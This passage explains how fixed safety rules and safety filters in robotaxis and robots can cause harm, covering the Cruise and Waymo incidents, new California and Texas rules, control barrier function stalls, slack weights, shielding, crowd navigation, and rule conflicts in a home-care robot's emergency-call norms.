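Fixed routines can also cause harm by moving a car or switching off its driving system. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, but an automatic routine then began to pull it over to the side of the road, and the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

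Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another collision and obstruct rescuers. Pulling over is dangerous, however, when someone is under the car. The pull-over routine explains why the car moved, but perception probably failed as well, since detecting a person underneath would have been an obvious reason to stay put. A rule against any movement after contact with a person would have prevented the dragging, but it would also have held the car in place if rescuers needed it to move.

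The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, revoked Cruise's permit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, this followed claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and its robotaxi service has closed.

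The committee's briefing also describes an earlier crash, in October 2021, in which a test vehicle operated by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Tiny rounding errors in the software had caused a diagnostic check to register a false mismatch between the vehicle's position and its map. The automated driving system switched itself off, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. Switching off a moving car's driving system protects people only if something else takes control. The cause resembles the valve logic at Fukushima, where a loss of power produced the same signal as a broken pipe. In both cases, a monitoring fault triggered a protective response to a danger that did not exist.

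### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

Robotaxis were obstructing traffic well before the blackout. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority asked state regulators to reject a Waymo expansion, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic lanes, some for minutes and some for hours. That August, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire engine. Activists also found that they could immobilise a robotaxi without access to its software by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet, which in effect created a false emergency.

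Two incidents in Austin, Texas, drew attention to the problem in 2026. Moon (2026) reports in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, but gives no cause. The other incident involved a fire engine, and its cause is also unknown. The evidence therefore does not show that a rule held either car in place. Several causes would look the same to a bystander. The car might have failed to recognise the siren, or recognised it and waited for remote assistance. A ban on crossing a lane marking might have stopped it from making way, a type of conflict that designers can address by ranking traffic rules. There may also have been no room.

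In August 2025 a driverless vehicle got stuck close to an active grass fire near Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. The reason it stopped is also unexplained. According to Senator Dave Cortese's office, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it. The obstruction lasted longer because people on the scene had no quick way to move the vehicle.

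The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) treated such incidents as a pattern in an open letter to developers on 8 July 2026. NHTSA (2026) had documented driverless vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the defence that these were rare "edge cases". He announced meetings with developers before the end of the month and threatened enforcement against companies that did not address significant safety concerns.

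Morrison called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency". The term covers both a car that does not detect a fire engine and one that detects it but responds badly. Failure to recognise flares or cones is a failure of perception, or at least of understanding what they mean. Any of the possible causes in Austin could also explain the blocked ambulances. The letter is evidence that a problem exists, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from fixed rules, because NHTSA named no companies or places and gave no number of incidents.

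### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo's driverless cars have also made the opposite error on freeways, continuing when they should have stopped or waited. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways.

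The agency's spokesperson called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended commercial freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

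Waymo had already tried to correct the problem before the November incidents. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger from one of the May incidents, who remembered seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car speeding up. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

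The recall suggests that perception failures caused the construction-zone incidents. A stricter ban on entering closed lanes would not have helped, because a car cannot follow the ban if it does not recognise the closure. The cause of the attempt to pass the patrol vehicles is less clear. The car may not have recognised the officers' manoeuvre, or it may have recognised it and still planned badly.

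Waymo's cars also failed to stop on roads other than freeways. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms extended, and more than 3,000 in 2026 after cars drove into standing water. The stalls during the December blackout therefore don't show that Waymo's cars were generally too cautious, since some were not cautious enough on freeways and flooded streets. There is no evidence that the update for dark signals contributed to the freeway incidents, which involved different roads and a different recognition task.

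The DMV's ban is itself a crude fixed rule. A car needs only a map to obey it, so it works even if the car cannot recognise a cone. But the ban also prevents all the Waymo freeway trips that would have gone well, and makes some journeys longer. The DMV will lift it once Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. *California to Waymo* (2026), from the trade publication Land Line, used data up to 19 November and still described the ban as in force.

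### What California and Texas now require

Before 2026, the California DMV could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, which it did sparingly. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it instead restrict a company's fleet size, roads, hours or weather conditions. These powers allowed a freeway ban that left Waymo's service on city streets running.

The same package, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lets local emergency officials declare a temporary exclusion zone, or geofence, by electronic message. Cars inside the zone must leave, and no others may enter. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

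A further law, Senate Bill 1246, adds duties that respond directly to the blackout. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, but its provisions take effect only on 1 July 2028. The text, which is available in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains both the current requirements and those that will replace them:

| Duty of the company | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an emergency official's call | 30 seconds | Current law |
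| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid a geofenced area | 2 minutes | Current law |
| Acknowledge a geofencing message | 2 minutes | From 1 July 2028 |
| Respond to every call or incident that needs remote support | Immediately, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car | From 1 July 2028 |
| Tell local authorities where affected cars are during a fleetwide failure | Immediately | From 1 July 2028 |
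| Send a technician when an emergency official requests one | Immediate dispatch, with arrival standards still to come from the DMV | From 1 July 2028 |

The 30-second limit would have prevented the 53-minute hold. It would not by itself have cleared the backlog, because it applies to calls from officials, not requests from cars. Current law also requires that the person who answers be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A car that rejected every recommendation from its remote assistants, a possibility Smith raised, would appear to violate this requirement.

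The statute gives the company two minutes to send the geofencing instruction but sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area. A car may receive the instruction promptly and still not move because it is stuck behind other traffic or needs a confirmation before it can cross the next intersection.

SB 1246 addresses the backlog by requiring enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, which the manufacturer works out from its own design, hazard analysis and planning. In the illustrative fleet above, an ordinary day needs about one session at a time, while the blackout needs about 20. The requirement would therefore have prevented the jam only if the company had planned for a citywide outage. The bill's exception for telecommunications failures leaves a larger gap, because a major earthquake could knock out traffic signals and mobile networks together.

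A minimum staffing ratio would be simpler. GovBuddy's summary of the bill mentions a minimum of one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles, but the enacted text contains no ratio. That ratio would have given the illustrative fleet 200 assistants, ten times as many as it needed during the outage, and almost all of them would have been idle on a normal day. The enacted text is cheaper for companies to comply with, but an inspector can count staff more easily than judge whether a hazard analysis considered the right disasters.

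The penalties also have limits. A court may fine a company up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency operations for more than 30 minutes, measured from when an official requests a technician rather than from when the car stops. A company would not incur this fine if its robotaxi delayed an ambulance by five minutes, even if the delay seriously harmed the patient. Failing to dispatch a technician or to report a fleetwide failure carries a separate fine of up to $5,000.

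Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis there blocked first responders. The new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency response plan that covered only a single stalled car would have been of little use in San Francisco. Before Texas acted, Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matthew Wansley had called for plans that also cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the robotaxis themselves.

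### Missing rates and missing logs

Nobody can calculate from public data how often robotaxis obstruct emergency services. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not cases where a car blocks a fire engine without hitting it. Before the new rules, the California DMV learned of cars stalled in traffic only from social media and news reports. San Francisco's transport authority also learned of them from emergency calls, but it believed these calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night with few witnesses.

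Crash figures don't measure how often robotaxis block the road. According to Land Line, Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, mostly because Waymo accounts for so much of the state's driverless traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Obstructions can increase even as the crash rate falls, since a car that stops in any uncertain situation may avoid collisions but still block the road.

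The figures from the blackout are unusually detailed, but they do not give a failure rate. Dividing the 1,593 long stops by the 7,000 dark signals would not produce one, because some cars may have stopped in ordinary congestion and one car may have stopped several times at the same place. There is also no equivalent count for human drivers, who also contributed to the gridlock.

California's new immobilisation reports will help somewhat. Companies must report how long a car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stalled at once. But a car counts as immobilised only if it cannot continue and somebody must retrieve or drive it, on the scene or remotely. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the blackout. So a stop that ended when a remote assistant answered would apparently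 not count, even if it lasted 15 minutes. The records that SB 1246 requires on obstructions and fleetwide failures may capture such cases from July 2028.

Companies also keep secret how much their cars depend on remote assistance. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them about this in February 2026, and they refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to his letter to NHTSA the following month (Markey, 2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how large an event would overwhelm the staff.

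The most important missing evidence for identifying deadlocks is the cars' internal logs, which would show whether a later layer rejected the AI policy's proposal to move. When police report a traffic violation by a driverless car, the California DMV may request video and data on the car's speed, steering and braking. Those records show the commands the car carried out, but not necessarily any that a safety filter rejected. A car held back by a rule could therefore leave the same records as one that had not noticed an ambulance.

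## Why a safety filter can leave a machine with no way out

Robotaxi companies keep their logs private, but the published mathematics of safety filters predicts that a filter can halt a machine even when the sensors, the AI policy and the filter itself all work as designed.

### How a control barrier function works

Many safety filters for robots use a control barrier function, usually written *h*, which turns the machine's state into a single number. The number is positive while the machine is safe, zero at the limit of safety and negative beyond it. For a robot that has to stay out of a disc, *h* can be the squared distance from the disc's centre minus the squared radius.

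A filter that acted only when *h* reached zero might act too late. It therefore limits how fast *h* may fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero. The robot may drive quickly towards a distant obstacle, slowly towards a near one, and not at all towards one that it is about to touch. For a robot at position *x* that obeys a velocity command *u* directly, the rule is

∇*h*(*x*) · *u* ≥ −*α h*(*x*).

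The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, because ∇*h* points in the direction in which *h* rises fastest. Engineers choose *α*, a positive number. A large *α* lets the robot approach faster. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a setting as less restrictive but more short-sighted.

For a disc with a radius of 1 metre centred at (0, 0), *h* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² − 1. If *α* is 1, the robot may approach the disc at up to 0.75 metres per second when it is at (2, 0). The limit falls to about 0.1 metres per second at (1.1, 0) and to zero at (1, 0), on the disc's edge.

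The filter receives a command *u*ᴀɪ from the AI policy and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ᴀɪ‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · *u* ≥ −*α h*(*x*).

If the proposed command obeys the rule, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest permitted command. Choi and colleagues explain that control barrier functions are popular partly because they impose only one linear constraint on the command at each state, which keeps the design simple. However, the filter has no information about the task, so the permitted command closest to the proposed one may not be the most useful for the task.

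### A robot that stalls with a clear way round

Suppose the robot's goal is at (−3, 0), on the far side of the disc. Its AI policy steers it straight toward the goal, at a speed in units per second equal to the remaining distance. When the robot reaches (1, 0), the proposed command is (−4, 0), which points straight into the disc.

At that point *h* is zero and ∇*h* is (2, 0), so the rule becomes 2*u*₁ ≥ 0. The robot may move away from the disc or sideways along its edge, but not inwards. The closest permitted command to (−4, 0) is (0, 0), so the robot stops. Because it hasn't moved, the policy proposes the same command again and the filter returns (0, 0) again. If the robot were carrying a defibrillator to a patient at (−3, 0), it would wait 4 metres away indefinitely.

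The permitted set *P* contains many commands, including (0, 1), a sidestep that would start the robot round the disc. But (0, 1) is about 4.12 units from the proposed command and (0, 0) is only 4, so the filter selects (0, 0) and the robot stands still. Control theorists call a point where a system gets stuck like this an undesired equilibrium.

In this case a small push frees the robot. When the robot is at an angle *θ* around the disc from (1, 0), the filter removes the inward part of the command and leaves a speed of 3 sin *θ* along the edge, away from the stall. A nudge of one degree, or 1.7 centimetres, starts the robot moving sideways at about 5 centimetres per second, and it then speeds up. After about 1.7 seconds it reaches a point from which the straight line to the goal clears the disc. Only a robot that approaches exactly along the centre line stays stuck. This kind of stall point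 is called a saddle, because the robot moves towards it from straight ahead but away from it when displaced to either side.

If the obstacle is an oval 8 metres wide instead of a disc, but still 2 metres deep, the stall becomes attracting, which means the robot returns to it after any small push. The oval's edge at (1, 0) is nearly flat, so a step to the side takes the robot farther from the goal, and the policy steers it back.

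For a robot that heads straight for its goal, a simple comparison separates the two cases. Draw a circle around the goal that passes through the stall point. If the obstacle's edge curves away more sharply than the circle, a sideways push frees the robot. If the edge is flatter than the circle, the robot comes back. Here the circle has a radius of 4 metres, which gives the following results:

| Obstacle between robot and goal | After a small sideways push |
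|---|---|
| Disc 2 m across | Robot slides round and reaches the goal |
| Oval 2 m deep and 3 m wide | Robot slides round and reaches the goal |
| Oval 2 m deep and 8 m wide | Robot returns to the stall |
| Long straight wall, open at both ends | Robot returns to the stall |
| Wall with a recess facing the robot | Robot returns to the stall |

For an oval 2 metres deep, the change comes at a width of 4 metres. Attracting shapes such as walls, parked lorries and recesses are common in buildings and streets.

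### The proofs of 2020 and 2025

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that attracting stalls can occur even in very simple systems. Their controller is closely related to the filter above, but it computes its own command instead of correcting one from an AI policy. The command must satisfy a barrier rule. It should also meet a progress requirement, which is to keep reducing a function *V* that measures how far the system is from its goal. When the barrier rule makes the progress requirement impossible to meet, the controller may relax that requirement, at a penalty.

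The first theorem locates every equilibrium for "control-affine" systems, in which a command's effect on the motion is proportional to the command's size. The second gives a condition under which a stall attracts nearby trajectories, but only for a robot whose velocity is commanded directly and for a convex *V*. The condition compares the curvature of *V* with that of the obstacle, as in the circle comparison above.

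Their example shows that even a disc can trap a robot if the pull towards the goal is uneven. The goal is at (0, 0), and a disc with a radius of 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones, so a robot coming from above lines up with the disc's centre before it has passed the disc, and stops on top at (0, 4.5). Even a robot that started well to the side, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal. By their condition, any ratio above three would be enough to trap a robot in this layout.

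Reis and colleagues also proposed a modified controller that rotates *V* near the obstacle so that the pull never points straight into the surface. They proved that no stall then remains on the boundary if the barrier function is convex, and in simulation the trajectories that had stalled reached the goal. They left non-convex obstacles for later work. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) extended the search for equilibria in such controllers and proposed a different change to the optimisation.

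In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyze the filter that corrects a proposed command. They assume that the original controller would bring the system to its goal from any starting point without the filter, that the goal lies inside the safe region, and that the model of the machine is exact. They also assume that in every safe state some command satisfies the barrier rule with some margin, and that commands can be of any size.

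Under these assumptions, a filter can create stalls only on the boundary of the safe region. For the velocity-controlled robot, they occur exactly where the proposed command points straight into the obstacle. Retuning the filter does not remove them, because their location does not depend on *α* or on which valid formula the engineers choose for *h*. The condition applies at each point even if the controller would fail elsewhere, so a learned policy that keeps proposing the same inward command would stall there too.

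Mestres and colleagues showed that, for motion in a plane around a single bounded obstacle, the number of stalls is odd, leaving aside borderline cases, with one more saddle than attracting points. At least one stall therefore exists. An older topological result explains why. Some starting positions lead the robot round the left of the obstacle and others round the right, and a controller whose commands vary smoothly with position cannot steer the robot to either side from the dividing line. The proof does not cover a controller with memory, or one with an arbitrary rule such as "always pass on the left", and either might avoid the problem.

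Their other examples are less benign than a saddle:

- With a peanut-shaped obstacle, the dent between the two lobes traps a robot that heads straight for its goal.
- A hook-shaped obstacle traps one simple system whichever linear controller the designer picks, although a nonlinear one might escape.
- In three dimensions, a system can circle a ball-shaped obstacle forever. A monitor that looks for a machine at rest would miss this failure, because the machine never stops moving.

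These results do not establish how often real robots get stuck. A saddle holds a robot only if it starts on an exact line, so noise in the sensors or motors would usually free it. The risk from an attracting stall depends on how many starting positions lead to it, and Mestres and colleagues leave a fuller description of those regions to future work. Even a complete map of them would not be enough to estimate how often real machines end up there, because that depends on how often a wide obstacle lies between a robot and its goal, and on whether a separate route planner sends the robot around it before the filter has to act. Both teams illustrated their theorems with simulated trajectories, not records from machines in service.

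### Two distance rules that no command can satisfy

The stalled robot had permitted commands that the filter did not choose. A contradiction between rules is worse because it leaves no permitted commands. Suppose a vehicle must keep at least 2 metres from any object ahead and at least 2 metres from any object behind. While it waits in a queue, the car behind rolls closer until the two clearances total only 3 metres, 1 metre less than the rules require.

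Let *a* be the clearance ahead, *b* the clearance behind and *v* the vehicle's forward speed, and treat the other vehicles as stationary. With *α* equal to 1, the two barrier rules become

*v* ≤ *a* − 2 and *v* ≥ 2 − *b*.

If the vehicle is in the middle, both clearances are 1.5 metres. The front rule requires it to reverse at 0.5 metres per second or more, and the rear rule requires it to drive forward at least that fast, so standing still breaks both. No other position in the gap helps, because the two conditions are compatible only if *a* + *b* is at least 4, and here it is always 3.

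The optimisation has no solution, so the filter has no command to send. Unless the designers have prepared a better fallback, the vehicle will probably stop. Suppose firefighters need it to roll half a metre forward so that a stretcher can pass behind it. The rules forbid the move, even though the vehicle would still be a metre from the car in front and nobody would be in danger.

Each rule is reasonable and, on its own, always leaves a permitted speed, so an engineer who tested the rules one at a time would find no fault. But when no speed satisfies all the rules together, a better search for commands will not help, and somebody has to decide which rule the machine may break.

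### Slack variables and what their weights decide

Engineers often make that decision with slack variables. A slack variable is an amount by which the filter may break a rule, at a price. With slack *s*₁ for the front rule and *s*₂ for the rear rule, the problem becomes

minimise (*v* − *v*ᴀɪ)² + *p*₁*s*₁² + *p*₂*s*₂²

subject to *v* ≤ *a* − 2 + *s*₁ and *v* ≥ 2 − *b* − *s*₂.

The weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ set how heavily the filter penalizes breaking each rule. A solution now always exists, because the slack can be as large as necessary.

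Suppose the AI policy proposes to stay put, so that *v*ᴀɪ is zero. The vehicle drifts to the position where *p*₁(2 − *a*) = *p*₂(2 − *b*) and rests there. The two clearances together fall 1 metre short of what the rules demand, and the weights divide that metre between them:

| Weight of front rule : rear rule | Clearance ahead | Clearance behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.50 m | 1.50 m |
| 3 : 1 | 1.75 m | 1.25 m |
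| 10 : 1 | 1.91 m | 1.09 m |
| 100 : 1 | 1.99 m | 1.01 m |

At 100 to 1, the front rule is almost intact and nearly the whole shortfall falls on the rear rule. The designer has in effect ranked the front rule above the rear one, perhaps without thinking of the weights as a ranking. Unlike an explicit priority order, though, weights allow a large enough breach of the lower-weighted rule to outweigh a small breach of the higher-weighted one.

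The AI's request is also part of this ranking, with a weight of 1. If both distance rules have a weight of 100 and the policy keeps asking to drive forward at 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle moves 2.5 millimetres and stops. Slack lets the filter find a solution, but the vehicle still doesn't move the half metre that the firefighters need. It would cover that distance only if the front rule's weight were as low as 0.5, less than the weight of the request. Designers who add slack only to stop the software from reporting an error may never notice that their weights also decide whether the request or the distance rule takes priority.

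The controller that Reis and colleagues studied has a simpler ranking, in which safety has no slack and the demand for progress has a slack variable *w* with a penalty of *pw*². This keeps the optimisation solvable, but it also makes the stall possible, because the controller can always accept the penalty and stop making progress. Raising *p* does not cure the stall in the velocity-controlled case, since *p* drops out of the condition for an equilibrium on the obstacle's edge.

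A safety rule with slack no longer guarantees anything, because the filter may break it. One compromise is to split the rule into a hard minimum, which the vehicle may never breach, and a soft preference. If the minimum were, say, 0.3 metres and the preference 2 metres, the gap of 3 metres would satisfy both hard limits and leave room to move.

### A filter must always leave a permitted next action

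Slack deals with a contradiction after it arises. Designers can also try to prevent contradictions by requiring every permitted action to lead to a state that has at least one permitted action.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 10 metres to stop. When an obstacle is 9 metres ahead, the car has not yet broken a rule against touching it, but every possible command ends in a collision. A safety filter therefore has to treat that state as unsafe and start braking earlier. A suitable barrier function is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance.

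The definition of a control barrier function includes a version of this condition, requiring that at least one command satisfy the barrier rule at every safe state. But the basic definition allows commands of any size and considers one rule at a time. Real motors and brakes have limits, and a second rule can remove every command that the first one allows, as with the two distance rules above.

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielded reinforcement learning, an early application of safety filters to learning systems, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards by trial and error, so it will sometimes try dangerous actions, which a shield blocks. To build the shield, engineers write the safety rule in formal logic and supply a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment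 makes the worst possible moves, and finds all the states from which the system can keep the rule forever. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states.

A water tank shows how a shield differs from a filter that looks only one step ahead. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Its valve can add up to 2 litres per second, and once open it must stay open for at least 3 seconds to limit wear. At 95 litres, a filter that checks only the next second lets the valve open, because the level will be at most 97. Two seconds later the level may be 99 litres, and the valve must close to prevent a possible overflow even though the wear rule requires it to stay open for another second. A shield would have prevented this conflict by refusing to open the valve at any level above 94 litres.

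The guarantee holds only where the model matches the real system. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the shield's limit of 94 is too high. The calculation also becomes harder as the number of possible states grows, which is why engineers use simplified models.

Even a perfect shield guarantees only that *P* is never empty. *P* may still lack an emergency action, so the midnight door rule would pass the test. To prevent that kind of deadlock, designers would have to add the emergency to the specification. For instance, they could require that whenever the system detects a fall, some permitted sequence of actions lets paramedics in.

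The commands a filter permits can also protect one quantity while another runs out of control, because a barrier function often depends on only part of the machine's state. Choi and colleagues show that a filter can satisfy its constraint indefinitely while the variables it ignores grow without limit, even though they would have stayed bounded without the filter. They derive conditions that rule this out and advise engineers to check them before relying on a filter.

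### The freezing robot problem

Guaranteeing a robot a permitted next action is harder around people, because the robot has to predict where they will go. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how a robot freezes when its planner is too cautious about these predictions. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

Uncertainty about where people will move seems the obvious reason a machine gets stuck. A planner may know where a pedestrian is now, but that person could be anywhere in a wide area five seconds later. In a crowd, these areas overlap and cover the floor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person's path more precisely.

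Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that predicting each person's path more accurately is not enough to get a robot through a crowd. Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side along a corridor 3 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, the four gaps beside and between them are 37.5 centimetres each. A robot half a metre wide fits through none of them, even if it knows everyone's path perfectly. But if two neighbours each moved 10 centimetres away from the other, the gap between them would widen to 57.5 centimetres and the robot could pass. A planner that treats people's paths as fixed cannot account for them making room, so it stops or tries to go round the whole group, which can also be dangerous. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

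His remedy is to model people and the robot together. The model, called interacting Gaussian processes, assigns probabilities to sets of paths and gives more weight to those in which everyone makes a little room for everyone else. The robot then follows its own path from a likely set. It can enter a gap that is still too narrow because the model predicts that the gap will widen.

Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during busy hours, while overhead cameras tracked the diners. At densities near one person per square metre, the most developed version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler method that only reacts to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. This is much stronger evidence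 than a simulation would provide, but it comes from one hall, and the diners had little reason not to step aside.

*Frozone* (2020) predicts where a robot is likely to freeze and get in people's way, and steers the robot around that area. The method lowered the rate of freezing in moderately dense crowds, but could not prevent it entirely unless people cooperated.

Whether people cooperate depends on the space. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse for *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. Pairs built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a cramped workspace while a robot drove back and forth among them. The robot used the same planner throughout but five different ways of predicting how people would move. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still and one assumed they would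 keep their current speed and direction. The other two were a learned model and a model that assumed cooperation.

The cooperative model did not improve on the simpler ones. When the robot made room for participants, they often failed to make room in return, and the robot performed worse as a result. When the robot moved more efficiently, it often made the participants less efficient and less comfortable. These results do not refute Trautman's, since the task, the robots and the cooperative model were all different, and the participants were trying to finish building towers. People leaving a burning building would presumably be even less willing to make room for a robot, but neither experiment tested an emergency.

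## Finding conflicts in written rules before a system runs

An engineer can find the conflict between two distance rules with a little algebra. Other fixed rules are written in ordinary sentences, often by lawyers, doctors or residents rather than engineers. If someone translates these rules into a precise enough form, software can search them for conflicts before the machine starts work.

### A robot that must call for help and must not

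*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) analyses the rules of ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot helps the user cook pasta and calls emergency support when it detects a fire or a person on the floor.

The rules are written in SLEEC (short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural"), a language that reads much like English. Each rule names an event, such as a smoke alarm sounding, and the response the robot must give, often with a time limit. A rule can also refer to measures, which are values the robot reads when it needs them, such as whether the user agrees to a call. The word "unless" introduces a defeater, a condition that suspends the rule or replaces what it requires.

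Two of the printed rules concern emergency calls:

- Smoke rule: after a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: after detecting a person on the floor, the robot must call within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

The defeater in the fall rule protects the user's autonomy. Now suppose the user slips while cooking and tells the robot not to call anyone, and then the pan starts to burn. Let the fall happen at minute 0 and the smoke alarm at minute *s*. The smoke rule requires a call between *s* and *s* + 2, and the fall rule forbids one between 0 and 4. The rules clash if the whole period for the required call lies inside the ban:

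0 ≤ *s* and *s* + 2 ≤ 4, so 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 2.

An alarm at exactly 2 minutes also causes a clash, because *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines such periods to include their end points. The last column below shows the effect of a shorter ban, which Calinescu and colleagues suggest as a repair.

| Smoke alarm after the fall | Deadline for the call | With the 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
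|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 2 min | Clash | Robot may call after minute 1 |
| 1 min | 3 min | Clash | Robot may call just after minute 1 |
| 2 min | 4 min | Clash | Robot may call at once |
| 3 min | 5 min | Robot may call after minute 4 | Robot may call at once |
| 5 min | 7 min | Robot may call at once | Robot may call at once |

When the rules conflict, the robot breaks the fall rule if it calls and the smoke rule if it waits. The ban on calling can do harm even without a conflict, because if an alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot must wait another minute before it may report a fire.

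The paper's text does not match its table. The text describes a clash whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall and proposes cutting the ban "from 3 minutes to 1 minute", but the printed rule sets a 4-minute ban. With a 3-minute ban, the rules would clash only for alarms in the first minute. Under either ban, some alarms in the first three minutes cause no clash, because they sound late enough that the robot can wait for the ban to end and still meet its deadline. The paper may be counting every alarm during the ban as a clash, even if the robot can comply later.

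The shorter ban also leaves a small window in which the rules can conflict. Suppose the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called when the fall happens. The robot has 30 seconds left to call, but the fall starts a new one-minute ban on calling. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this conflict, but the smoke rule does not require it to call that quickly.

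### A person who cannot assent

The fall rule has a worse defect, unrelated to smoke. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the condition "does not assent" holds and the robot must not call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call for an unresponsive person on the floor. Strictly, the ban as printed lapses after 4 minutes, but nothing then requires a call, so the robot could leave the person there all day and still comply with the rule.

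The revised rule includes both repairs. After detecting a person on the floor, the robot must call within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call for 1 minute. To apply this rule, the robot must now be able to tell whether someone is responsive, which it could do by asking "Are you okay?" and using a deep-learning system to detect a reply.

After the minute is up, the revised rule neither requires nor forbids a call for someone who has refused one, so the robot might call against the user's wishes, or never call even though the user cannot get up. The rule treats a confused refusal like a considered one, which matters for users with cognitive impairments. An unconscious person may wait up to 4 minutes for the call, twice the limit after a smoke alarm. The exception also depends entirely on a detector that can be wrong.

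Timing causes other problems. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the robot checks a rule's conditions when the triggering event occurs. A user who answers the robot and faints 20 seconds later therefore still counts as responsive, and one who refuses help and then asks for it still has to wait for the ban to end. Each new event also starts a new period. If the robot's software reported "person on floor" every 30 seconds instead of once per fall, a conscious user who kept refusing help would renew the one-minute ban before it ran out, and the ban would again conflict with the smoke rule.

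Calinescu and colleagues also describe how the robot would enforce the revised rule while running, but the description differs from the rule. In the description, a smoke alarm takes priority over the ban, although the printed rules contain no such ranking. The robot also can't call unless the user assents, and the description doesn't mention responsiveness. Software that followed this wording literally would again fail to call for an unconscious person.

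### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

People can find a conflict between two short rules by reading them, but reading is unreliable when there are dozens of rules, each with its own exceptions and deadlines. Researchers have built two kinds of software checker for rules written in the SLEEC language.

One method, in a toolkit called SLEEC-TK, compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into a process, a formal description of the sequences of events that the rule allows, with time advancing in ticks. A program called a model checker then explores the possible sequences and reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules. It also reports pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

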